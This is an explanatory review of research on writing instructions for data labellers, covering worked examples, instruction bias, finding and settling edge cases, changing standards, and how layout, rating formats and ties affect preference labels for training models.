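In Doroudi and colleagues' study, people learned less when they tried a question before seeing the expert's solution. A common mistake was to submit the answer to one step as the final answer, and this made up a smaller share of the wrong answers in that group than in any other. But on the one question without an obvious trap of this kind, only 26% of the group's answers were correct, compared with 43% for people with no training. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers used the solution to see what they had got wrong and didn't study the rest. Those who had answered correctly may also have decided they were doing well enough and put in less effort.

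Expert solutions take time to write, and some requesters don't know how to solve the task themselves. In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues therefore tried to make better use of other workers' solutions. People who checked a short solution and then a long one got 59% of the test questions right, the same as people who read expert solutions. The researchers also say that checking other workers' solutions can be more effective than reading an expert's. They base this on 34 people, whom they selected afterwards for having checked a medium-length solution and then a particularly long one. This group got 69% right, but the researchers report a significant difference only from people who had checked unfiltered solutions, so the idea is promising but needs another test.

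A search question has a correct answer, and the example shows a way to reach it. The closest equivalent for preference judgements would be a pair of responses with an expert's reasons for choosing one. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, but it suggests using few examples. In an early trial, some workers thought it unreasonable to have to read three expert solutions before starting, so the researchers settled on two.

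Researchers still need to talk to labellers after giving them examples and practice. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students marked up contributions to public consultations in France. They attended a live presentation with correctly labelled examples, then did three practice items. When a third of the work was done, the researchers met them to discuss difficult cases. Median accuracy in classifying passages as statements, premises or solutions rose from 63% before the meeting to 77% after it, but the mean rose only from 64% to 66%. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the meeting.

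### When labellers copy the examples

Examples have a drawback when labellers write text, because people tend to copy them. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) calls this priming and warns that it can lead to systematic differences in what people write.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied how often crowd workers repeated patterns from the examples in their instructions. They looked at 14 language benchmarks, which are collections of questions for training and testing models, all written by crowd workers. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the data. On average, this pattern covered 73% of the examples and 61% of the data. In one benchmark about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", and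 so did 88% of the workers' questions, although they could have asked the same thing in many other ways.

Some of these patterns would have been common even without the examples. In several benchmarks, the pattern was "what" followed by a word such as "is" or "did". In one of these, only one of the seven examples had the pattern but about 40% of the questions did, probably because that is how people ask questions in English. But Parmar and colleagues counted only one pattern per benchmark (or per type of question, in one case), so they would have missed subtler copying. The average of 61% therefore doesn't measure how much the examples influenced the questions.

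Better evidence comes from a small comparison in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two benchmarks, using instructions with and without examples.

| Benchmark | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Working out who or what a text refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The students also used more varied wording without examples. The number of different patterns rose from four to ten for the first benchmark and from five to nine for the second. The percentages are rough because only ten people took part, but the differences are large. Even without examples, more than a third of the questions used "how long", so the phrase was a natural choice for many people.

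#### The effect on models

Copying matters if a model learns the pattern instead of the task. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks, using either all the questions or only those that followed the pattern. They then tested the models separately on questions with and without the pattern. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Google's language model T5 on the six benchmarks for which they trained both a smaller and a larger version of the model.

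| Model | Training questions | Test questions with the pattern | Test questions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Only those with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Smaller T5 | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| Larger T5 | Only those with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Larger T5 | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The seventh benchmark, DROP, tests reasoning with numbers, and many of its questions ask how many points or touchdowns a team scored. A different model trained only on such questions scored 75.7 on new questions of that kind and 31.8 on the rest. When it was trained on all the questions, the scores were 76.0 and 78.9. The model evidently scored 31.8 because it had not been trained on the other questions, not because they were inherently harder.

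For the other six benchmarks, the gap that remained after training on all the questions could partly reflect harder questions. Any part of the gap that comes from copying makes the models look better than they are, because about 62% of the test questions also followed the pattern. The larger T5 had a smaller gap, but size didn't help BART. Both versions of BART scored about 10% lower on questions without the pattern, even after training on all the questions. All of these models are very small by current standards, so the results can't show how much the problem affects today's models.

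#### Writing text and choosing between answers

Parmar and colleagues use the term "instruction bias" for labellers' tendency to copy wording from the examples they are shown. It is mainly a problem when labellers write questions, prompts or demonstrations, because the copied wording becomes part of the data. A labeller who compares two chatbot replies adds only a choice, and examples can't change the wording of the prompt or replies, which the requester has already picked.

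Worked examples can mislead labellers in preference tasks. If the longer reply happens to win in eight out of ten examples, some labellers might conclude that longer replies are better. The requester can reduce this risk by balancing the examples for length, order and style, and by giving the reason for each choice.

Parmar and colleagues recommend that requesters keep a growing pool of varied examples and show each labeller a different random sample. They also suggest rewording examples with a language model and watching for repeated patterns while the data is coming in. They didn't test these remedies. The pool would need careful selection, because if 60% of the collected questions begin the same way, a random sample of five will contain three of them on average.

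A rotating pool of examples suits writing tasks, where the requester wants variety. It's riskier when labellers have to apply one standard, because people who see different examples may interpret it differently. For those tasks, a requester could show everyone the same core examples and rotate only the rest.

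## Finding and settling edge cases

Even a simple question like "Is there a dog in this image?" can need instructions, because a labeller may come across a wolf, a bronze statue, a cartoon or a stuffed toy. Pradhan and colleagues use this question to show that the right answer depends on what the requester wants the labels for. A requester training a self-driving car wants to know about animals the car should avoid, so a wolf might count and a stuffed toy wouldn't. An online shop building a product search might want the toy and not the wolf.

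It therefore helps to tell labellers what the data is for. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists not knowing the purpose as a separate source of error, because it leads labellers to misjudge what is relevant. Stating the purpose settles many cases at once, but the labeller working on the self-driving car would still have to decide about a dog looking out of another car's window.

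### Asking labellers to find the gaps

Pradhan and colleagues propose a procedure with three steps, which they call find, resolve and label:

1. Crowd workers read the draft instructions and search the web for images that the instructions leave unclear. Each worker uploads an image and gives the problem a short name, such as "toy dog".
2. The requester looks through the images and clicks on the useful ones to mark them as "yes" or "no" examples.
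3. The software adds these examples to the instructions, and labellers try them out on a sample of the data. If the labels aren't good enough, the requester goes back to the first step.

Unlike labellers in a pilot, these workers can submit anything they find online, including cases that hardly need a rule. One sent a picture of a hot dog, which few labellers would mistake for a dog.

Pradhan and colleagues' own instructions had gaps. In early trials, some workers sent more pictures of toy dogs, which the researchers had already given as their example. Others sent pictures that were ambiguous but had nothing to do with dogs. The researchers had to add that each example should be new and relate to the question.

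Some of the workers' examples surprised the researchers. One worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua with the name "toy dog", which they learned is a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as Dog the Bounty Hunter, a reality television star.

The researchers also tested whether workers do better when they can see what others have already found. Of the 15 workers who could, 14 sent a valid example, compared with 9 of the 15 who saw only the researchers' example. But the first group found five useful kinds of edge case and the second found four, so seeing earlier finds seems to have helped people understand the task more than it helped them find new problems.

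### How much the examples helped

For the main experiment, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions and invented two purposes for each, making six tasks. All six used the same 40 images, which ranged from ordinary dogs to aeroplanes. The researchers compared five forms of instruction, and nine people labelled every image under each form. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Question | What counted as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous pictures | Names of ambiguous cases | Pictures and names |
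|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals similar to dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
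| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Is there a toy dog? | Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Ambiguous example pictures worked better than random ones in five of the six tasks, and by an average of about 8 percentage points across all six. The biggest gain, 23 points, came in the task where wolves counted as dogs. In that task, random examples worked slightly worse than no examples, perhaps because they confirmed the ordinary meaning of "dog".

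Short names beat pictures in all six tasks, by an average of 3.6 points, probably because a name states the category, while labellers have to work out which feature of a picture matters. If the requester marks a picture of a dog statue in a museum "no", they could be ruling out statues or anything indoors.

Chance could easily produce a gap of four or five points between names and pictures in a single task, even if every label were independent, and the true margin is wider because each person labelled ten images. Only the 10.5-point gap in the first "fake dog" task is clearly larger. However, all six gaps favour names, and by chance all six would point the same way only 3% of the time, so this is some evidence for names. Pradhan and colleagues also report that names alone did better than names with pictures, but the averages, 89.3% and 88.6%, are too close to show a real difference.

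#### Cases the examples didn't cover

A requester may not have to settle every edge case, because labellers can extend a rule to similar items. In the task where wolves counted as dogs, the ambiguous examples included a robot dog marked "no" but no stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys was still 100% when labellers were shown these examples, compared with 22% when they were shown random ones. But on a mix of other ambiguous images that the examples didn't cover, accuracy was 76% with ambiguous examples and 82% with random ones. Labellers seem to extend a rule well only when the new case closely resembles an example.

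Labellers still found wolves and similar animals difficult. They got 15% of these labels right with random examples, 44% with ambiguous pictures and 74% with names. Those who answered wrongly probably recognised the wolf and rejected it. An example picture of a wolf marked "yes" wouldn't have corrected them if they took the animal for a husky. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of species to tell such animals from dogs, but mistaking a wolf for a dog can't explain these errors, because it would have led to the correct answer. The percentages are consistent with only 27 labels for each form of instruction (nine people and three images), so the comparison is rough.

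#### Agreement on the wrong answer

With random examples, an average of between seven and eight of the nine labellers rejected each wolf or similar animal. A requester without gold labels would see near-unanimous answers and probably trust them.

Across all the ambiguous images in that task, not just the wolves, labellers were right only 42% of the time, compared with 99% on the unambiguous ones. In the "fake dog" task where similar animals counted, the figures were 42% and 87%.

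#### Limits of the experiment

All six tasks were about dogs and used the same 40 images. The researchers also acted as the requester, so they invented the purposes, chose the examples and decided which answers were correct. Telling people that statues don't count and then testing them on statues was bound to help, provided they read the instructions. The experiment had no group whose requester spent ten minutes thinking of edge cases on their own. It therefore supports settling edge cases in advance, but it doesn't show that crowd workers need to find them.

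The gains would also be smaller in most real datasets. The accuracy figures imply that more than half of the images were ambiguous in the task where wolves counted as dogs. If only 5% of a dataset were ambiguous, accuracy with random examples would be about 96%, and perfect rules for the edge cases would add about 3 points. Those 3 points could still be important if, for example, the edge cases are animals on a road.

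### Other ways to find edge cases

#### Starting from disagreement

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a tool that looks for edge cases in the requester's own data. Workers label a sample using the draft instructions, and the software picks out the items they disagree on. Other workers say whether each of these items could have more than one correct answer. If so, they suggest a rule, such as one for toy birds in a task about birds. If not, they write a test question with an explanation. The software groups the suggestions and shows the requester the largest groups first. The requester uses them to revise the instructions and chooses test questions that labellers must pass before starting.

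To test Sprout, the researchers asked 11 students to improve the instructions for two tasks, spotting cars in images and recognising travel websites. Each student had 18 minutes per task, using Sprout for one and sorting items without workers' help for the other. Most students preferred Sprout. Two experts who didn't know which method each student had used scored the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguity they covered. For the car task, one expert's scores averaged 4.0 with Sprout and 2.8 without it, and the other's averaged 3.2 and 2.0. For the travel task, there was no difference.

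Even the differences for the car task could be due to chance, since gaps that large would appear about 11% of the time if the methods were equally good. Bragg and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the new instructions led to better labels, because each student had a different idea of what should count as a car. Covering more cases may not be enough to improve labels, because fuller text made no significant difference for the labellers of surgical images.

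Sprout is fairly cheap. Comments from three workers on each of 300 images, at 5 cents per answer, cost $45. But its usual filter would miss the wolves, since labellers mostly agreed about them. Workers in the student experiment reviewed all 300 items, which avoids this problem but costs more.

#### Questions during the work

Labellers can also ask about a problem when they reach it. Manam and Quinn (2018) tested this in *WingIt* with 304 crowd workers and 34 search tasks containing 65 planted ambiguities. One task asked for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie" without saying which film. Some workers could ask a question and others could edit the instructions, but both had to guess what the requester wanted. Some groups waited for the requester to confirm or correct the guess, usually within three minutes, while others carried on without a reply.

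| What workers could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% |
| Ask, without waiting for a reply | 41% |
| Edit, without waiting for a reply | 40% |
| Ask and get a reply | 63% |
| Edit and get a reply | 64% |

Asking and editing worked equally well, but only when the requester replied. Workers could often see that something was unclear, but couldn't reliably guess what the requester wanted. Without a reply, each guess became part of the instructions for later workers, so a wrong guess could mislead them too. Manam and Quinn think the harm from wrong guesses cancelled out the benefit of right ones.

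Waiting for a reply raised the median completion time from 136 to 173 seconds, which seems a small increase for a gain of over 20 points in accuracy. Keeping a requester always available is harder. The researchers acted as the requester and already knew about every ambiguity, whereas a real requester might need time to decide. Even with replies, workers who asked questions resolved only 25 of the 65 ambiguities, so many gaps probably went unnoticed.

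#### Letting the requester decide later

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that full guidelines often take too much work to write, even for simple categories. In their system, workers label the items, explain their answers where they disagree, and read each other's explanations. The workers then sort the disputed items into groups, such as dog statues or cartoons, and the requester decides how to label each group.

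The requester doesn't need to foresee edge cases and can change a decision without paying for new labels. But workers have to explain and sort every disputed item, which Bragg and colleagues consider too expensive for a large dataset. They also point out that Chang and colleagues tested the system with simulated requesters.

#### Trained labellers who revise the rules together

Trained labellers at organisations such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, were revising guidelines long before these tools existed. The process Pradhan and colleagues describe resembles a pilot with experts, with repeated rounds of labelling, discussion and revision. The Consortium also turns common edge cases into a decision tree, a series of questions that leads every labeller to the same answer.

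This takes far more of everyone's time than a crowd task, but trained labellers can discuss a problem as soon as they meet it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) worked this way in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, when they relabelled part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They expected earlier research on the dataset's flaws to be enough for writing reliable guidelines in advance, but their seven labellers kept finding new problems, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and discussing them in a group chat.

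The team first asked labellers to mark every visible object, but this included specks they could identify only by zooming in and looking at the surroundings. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first glance.

### When the requester's standard changes

The ImageNet team couldn't have written the final rules at the start, because they worked out what they wanted by looking at images. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label. A requester who begins by rejecting every wolf might accept one after seeing a wolfdog, a cross between a wolf and a dog. The earlier labels then follow a standard the requester no longer holds.

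*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a test in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time and changed the label on about 37 pages.

An expert can change a label without changing their standard. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But if the experts were only careless or unsure, about as many labels should have changed from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". For 37 changed yes-or-no labels, a split of 19 to 18 would suggest noise, while a split of 25 to 12 would be statistically significant. Six of the nine experts had a significant imbalance, which is good evidence that their standards had changed. The other three might have been inconsistent, or their standards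 might have become stricter on some pages and looser on others.

Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling as a remedy. People sort items into "yes", "no" and "maybe", and make named groups within each, such as "lions" in a task about cats. If they change their mind about lions, they can move the whole group. In the researchers' experiments, people who used this method revised more of their labels and labelled more consistently than people who chose a category for each item. However, requesters in Bragg and colleagues' experiment rarely made groups, and one complained that it took too long.

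#### The cost of relabelling

Concept evolution is easy to handle while one person is sorting a sample, but expensive once the main collection has started. Suppose a requester has paid for half of a 40,000-item dataset and then changes a rule about statues that affects 1% of items. About 200 of the finished labels may now be wrong, but the requester doesn't know which. With three labellers per item at 10 cents each, relabelling all 20,000 items would cost $6,000. If the labellers had recorded which items were statues, relabelling only those would cost $60.

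The requester could also leave the old labels unchanged. Only 0.5% of the dataset would follow the old rule, which might not matter much overall. But about half of the statues would have each label, so the requester couldn't use the data to check how well a model handles statues.

Careful preparation doesn't always prevent this. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results from medical trials, labellers refined the guidelines over batches of 10, 30 and 92 article summaries before finalising version 1. Three later updates still led to a second version, and the team had to revise 500 summaries. One update only clarified how to treat "or" in phrases such as "grade 3 or worse". Many of the changes recorded in *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset on prion disease, were just as small. For example, the two labellers didn't mark "died" as a complication of the disease at first, but the final rules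 required it.

Companies also have trouble when labelling rules change. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on data for self-driving cars. One described adding a property to the labels and sending finished batches back for correction. The researchers found that teams often had to adapt to new rules without updated documents or proper training, so a change meant to improve consistency could reduce it. Another interviewee estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start, though that estimate isn't specifically about changed rules.

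Requesters can reduce rework by looking for edge cases before the main collection and recording which version of the rules each label followed. Asking labellers to tag unusual items would also make later changes easier, although it adds a little work to every item.

### Cases that a rule shouldn't settle

A requester can't write a rule for every case. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that the more you try to pin edge cases down, the more exceptions you find, and another pointed out that guidelines can't be both concise and complete. It makes sense to write rules for the cases that are common or would cause the most harm if labellers got them wrong, and to rely on labellers to extend those rules to similar items.

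A more serious objection is that settling every case by rule imposes one answer even where informed people disagree. This hardly matters for wolves, because a labeller who learns that the data is for a self-driving car has no reason to insist on excluding them. But people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive even when they know why the requester is asking. A rule would raise agreement by telling some of them to give an answer they think is wrong, and nobody using the labels would know about the disagreement.

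A requester can tell these situations apart by explaining the purpose of the task to a few labellers and asking them to judge the disputed items again. If they now agree, the instructions had a gap that a rule can fill. If they still disagree and can give reasons, adding a rule would mean taking sides. That can be right for a company enforcing its own policy, but not for a researcher studying opinion.

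A requester who needs a single answer can still keep a record of the disagreement. Volkov and colleagues marked toy guns, along with other toys, drawings and imitations, so that people who use their data can include or exclude them. For a disputed joke, the requester could record both the label under the company's policy and what each labeller thought before reading the policy.

Rules can also settle a question without anyone noticing it. All seven of Volkov and colleagues' labellers had a European background, and the researchers say they may have missed cultural nuances in classes such as the abaya, a loose robe that many Muslim women wear. If everyone on a team has the same idea of what counts as an abaya, they will label the images consistently and have nothing to raise in the group chat. Labellers who grew up around people wearing abayas would be more likely to spot the edge cases.

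## How wording, order and answer options change the answers

After settling the edge cases, a requester still has to decide how to word the question. In surveys, asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television gets different answers from asking whether it should "allow" them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Annotation Sensitivity*, and note that such changes affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. That makes sense if people often form opinions on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue labellers do.

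### Five layouts of one task

To test whether labelling tasks have the same problem, Kern and colleagues hired 917 people in the US to label 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could reread the definitions at any time. A tweet could be hateful, offensive, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

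| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both options and "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

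A requester using the fourth layout would find a quarter more hate speech than one using the first, even if both used the same tweets and definitions.

People who saw both questions on a single screen gave about 78 "yes" labels per 100 tweets across the two questions, while the other groups gave between 87 and 91. Kern and colleagues suggest that people using the single screen may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied. Seeing both options together may also have made them think too hard about the difference, or the order of the buttons may have mattered. The researchers didn't test a version with the buttons reversed, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

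When labellers went through all the tweets once for each question, they answered "yes" less often to the question that came second. The drop was 1.7 percentage points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. The researchers suspect that the labellers were getting tired.

The 6.7-point gap between the highest and lowest hate speech figures is too large to be chance, even though each person labelled about 50 tweets and those labels are not independent. The effect of question order within a tweet is much less certain. Labellers marked 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. The paper reports this 1.4-point difference as highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.93. But treating every label as independent gives a t-statistic of only about 2.1, and allowing for the many labels from each person should lower it further.

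Four of the same researchers had found a bigger order effect in 2022, when the figures were 46.6% and 39.3%. The single screen produced the most "offensive" labels in that experiment and the fewest in 2023. Layout can change the labels, but a requester can't yet predict in which direction.

#### Models trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, on the labels from each layout. They tested the models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five layouts. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%.

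The differences were small. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The layout with two screens and offensive language first produced the best model for offensive language but the worst for hate speech, so no layout was best for both.

Models tended to do worse at predicting "offensive" labels collected on the single screen, whichever layout their training labels came from. A developer comparing two models should therefore test both on labels collected in the same way. The models did not do best on test labels collected in the same layout as their training labels, which suggests that labellers were not applying a separate standard in each layout.

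Each layout had its own group of about 180 labellers, and the experiment didn't repeat any layout with a second group, so differences of two or three points between models could partly come from who happened to be in each group. Kern and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, but this only reduces random variation from training.

They recommend using several layouts in one project, so that the quirks of one don't affect all the labels. That seems sensible when nobody knows which layout is best, as long as the requester records which layout each label came from. It's a poor choice for tracking opinion over time, because a change in the mix of layouts could look like a change in opinion.

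### Ratings and comparisons

Ratings and preference judgements can also give different results for the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score a language model's answers one at a time from 1 to 7. People also compared the same answers in pairs and chose a winner or called them equal. Both formats had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied, the result differed from the direct comparison for 59% of 500 pairs.

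The two formats contradicted each other less than that figure suggests. They produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs. For another 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Many of these ties probably came from the rating scale. Around 80% of the answers scored above 4, so two answers could easily get the same score even if a labeller comparing them side by side would have preferred one.

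People also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons the same way gives 63.1%. The benchmark is rough, but it suggests that changing the format may have caused little more disagreement than changing the person.

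Rating answers and comparing them might still draw attention to different qualities. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the dense one down for not following the request. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters rewarding dense answers and people in the comparison task preferring accurate ones. The examples show that people gave different reasons in the two formats, but not which qualities each format favours.

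The format can matter more when people judge the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 requests. When human judges compared these answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the rating-trained one raised it to 39.2%. When the judges rated the answers instead, the gains were nearly the same, at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A developer who tested only with comparisons would have concluded that comparisons were clearly the better training data.

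Comparisons can also be faster than ratings. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, analysed data from 360 people who used one of six formats to improve news summaries or photographs. People needed less time per item to choose between two options than to rate one. Ranking a longer list took more time per screen than comparing a pair, but no more time per item. The researchers recommend letting people rank several items and show how far apart the items are. However, their participants were adjusting results to their own taste. A labeller who has to check facts in five long answers could find it much harder to keep all the answers in mind.

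### Ties and "can't tell"

A labeller who doesn't want to pick a winner may think both answers are equally good or equally bad, or may not know enough to judge. Ou and colleagues distinguish having no preference from not knowing one's preference, and a labelling task should too. In the earlier painkiller example, two replies that give the same correct dose in different words are a tie. A labeller who doesn't know the dose should choose "can't tell". If both cases share one button, the dataset may record a wrong dose as equal to a right one.

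#### No tie option

Without a tie option, labellers have to choose somehow. The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for ties, but a 1967 extension by Rao and Kupper does. It assumes that people notice a difference only when it passes some threshold, and gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where a larger ν means more ties and ν = 1 gives the ordinary formula. If ν is 3, two equally good answers tie half the time. If A's score is 1 point higher, A wins 47.5% of the time, loses 10.9% and ties the rest.

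If the requester removes the tie button and labellers toss a coin whenever they would have used it, A wins 68% of the time. Training a reward model with the ordinary formula would then give an estimated gap of 0.77 instead of 1. A true gap of 3 would be estimated at about 2.5, which is a proportionally smaller error. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes a similar argument using simulated labels.

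When labellers can't decide between two responses, they may choose the one on the left or follow a rule like NVIDIA's, which favours the shorter response. Either would bias the data, whereas choosing at random would only add noise.

#### What to do with ties

Developers who collect ties often discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the makers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before one stage of training. The researchers tested the effect of keeping such pairs in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding near-ties as if they had a winner made the model's translations and summaries worse. Versions of the method that used a formula allowing for ties, such as Rao and Kupper's, avoided this loss.

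The researchers selected these ties by computer instead of asking people to report them. For translation, they took the two versions with the closest automatic quality scores, and for summaries they used a trained model to pick the closest pairs. The experiment suggests that a requester can offer a tie option without harming the model being trained, if the training method handles ties. It doesn't show that ties reported by people improve the model.

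The meaning of a draw also depends on what the requester is measuring. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, users put a question to two anonymous models and pick a winner or declare a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets were draws. Ranking systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, all four ranking systems they tried predicted later votes more accurately. The average gain was 0.5% to 3%, so a system that had been right 44% of the time might be right 45% of the time.

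Draws were 37% more likely for questions rated as very easy and 35% more likely for those with the most objective answers, while how close the models' ratings were made little difference. If two models correctly name the capital of France, a draw is the right judgement of their answers but doesn't help much to show which model is better. A reward model can still learn from that draw, because it scores answers. Harder questions are more useful for ranking models.

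### What else labellers can see

A labeller who sees that an answer has many upvotes may favour it for that reason. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. The researchers hid the vote counts, dates and authors' names, and randomised which answer in each pair appeared on the left. Random order spreads the advantage of being on the left evenly between the two sources, although people still favour that side. Both precautions seem sensible, but the researchers didn't measure how much difference they made.

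People can also change their answers when they think an AI system will learn from them, according to research cited by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have. This complicates the earlier advice to explain the purpose of a task, because a requester who wants to know what people enjoy may instead learn what they think an AI should be taught.

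#### A second look

Some interfaces let people go back and change an answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions, saw each question again with an earlier answer, and decided whether to change it without getting any new information. The table shows their average results and those of a majority vote.

| Task | Average person, first → second | Majority vote, first → second |
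|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice mathematics, correct | 83.0% → 88.0% | 90.3% → 97.6% |
| Questions about time and sequence, correct | 38.2% → 40.0% | 44.8% → 58.0% |
| Guessing a film reviewer's score out of 10, mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 1.75 → 1.51 |

People improved on all three tasks, while the five language models in the main comparison got worse at the film task and barely changed on the others. Tao and colleagues found that people made fewer changes than the models, but that more of those changes were improvements.

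The experiment doesn't show whether people gained from checking their first answer or from spending more time on the question. A second look also costs money, and on every task a vote among people who had answered once beat the average person who had answered twice. A second look makes most sense for correcting slips and for difficult items that few people are qualified to judge.

All three tasks also had a known answer. When someone changes a preference between two chatbot replies, the requester can't tell whether the second choice is more considered or just different.

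### Judging part of an unfinished task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied a question that labellers could read in two ways. The labellers watched short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid and said which of two paths they preferred. The van hadn't always finished its journey, so a labeller could judge either what it had earned so far or how well it was doing.

Suppose a van loses 1 point for each move, earns 1 point for each coin it collects, and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. Coins disappear once collected. The van starts six moves from the goal. On path A, it collects three coins in three moves but ends up nine moves from the goal. On path B, it drives three moves straight towards the goal.

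| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 3 − 3 = 0 | −3 |
| Best final score still possible | 0 + 50 − 9 = 41 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 41 = 3 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Regret is how much worse the final score will be than the best one possible from the start, even if the van makes no more mistakes. A labeller who goes by the score so far should favour A, and one who goes by regret should favour B. Putting each difference of 3 into the logistic formula gives the probability of choosing A:

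- by score so far: 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%
- by regret: 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 5%

Two people can therefore agree on what coins, moves and the goal are worth and still choose opposite paths. The training program has to assume one way of choosing, and most programs assume that labellers compare the scores so far. If a labeller picks B because it shows better planning, such a program will treat B as having earned more during those three moves. It may then learn that coins are worthless, or that driving towards the goal earns points in itself.

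The problem hardly arises with a single chatbot reply, which is complete when the labeller sees it. It could matter for longer work, such as when a labeller compares two half-finished programs, one of which passes more tests now while the other has a better design. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models on long tasks like this.

#### Three ways to change how people choose

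Developers can look for a formula that fits how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the reverse, which was to get people to choose in the way the formula assumes. They first taught everyone what coins, moves and the goal were worth. They then tried three methods, each with a control group, a group steered towards the score so far and a group steered towards regret:

- **Displayed quantities.** Labellers saw the score or the regret figures next to each path. Nobody told them to use the numbers.
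- **Training.** Labellers learned to calculate one of the quantities, worked through an example and practised with feedback.
- **A changed question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", labellers saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the path the intended rule favours, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

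| Method | People per group | Score so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

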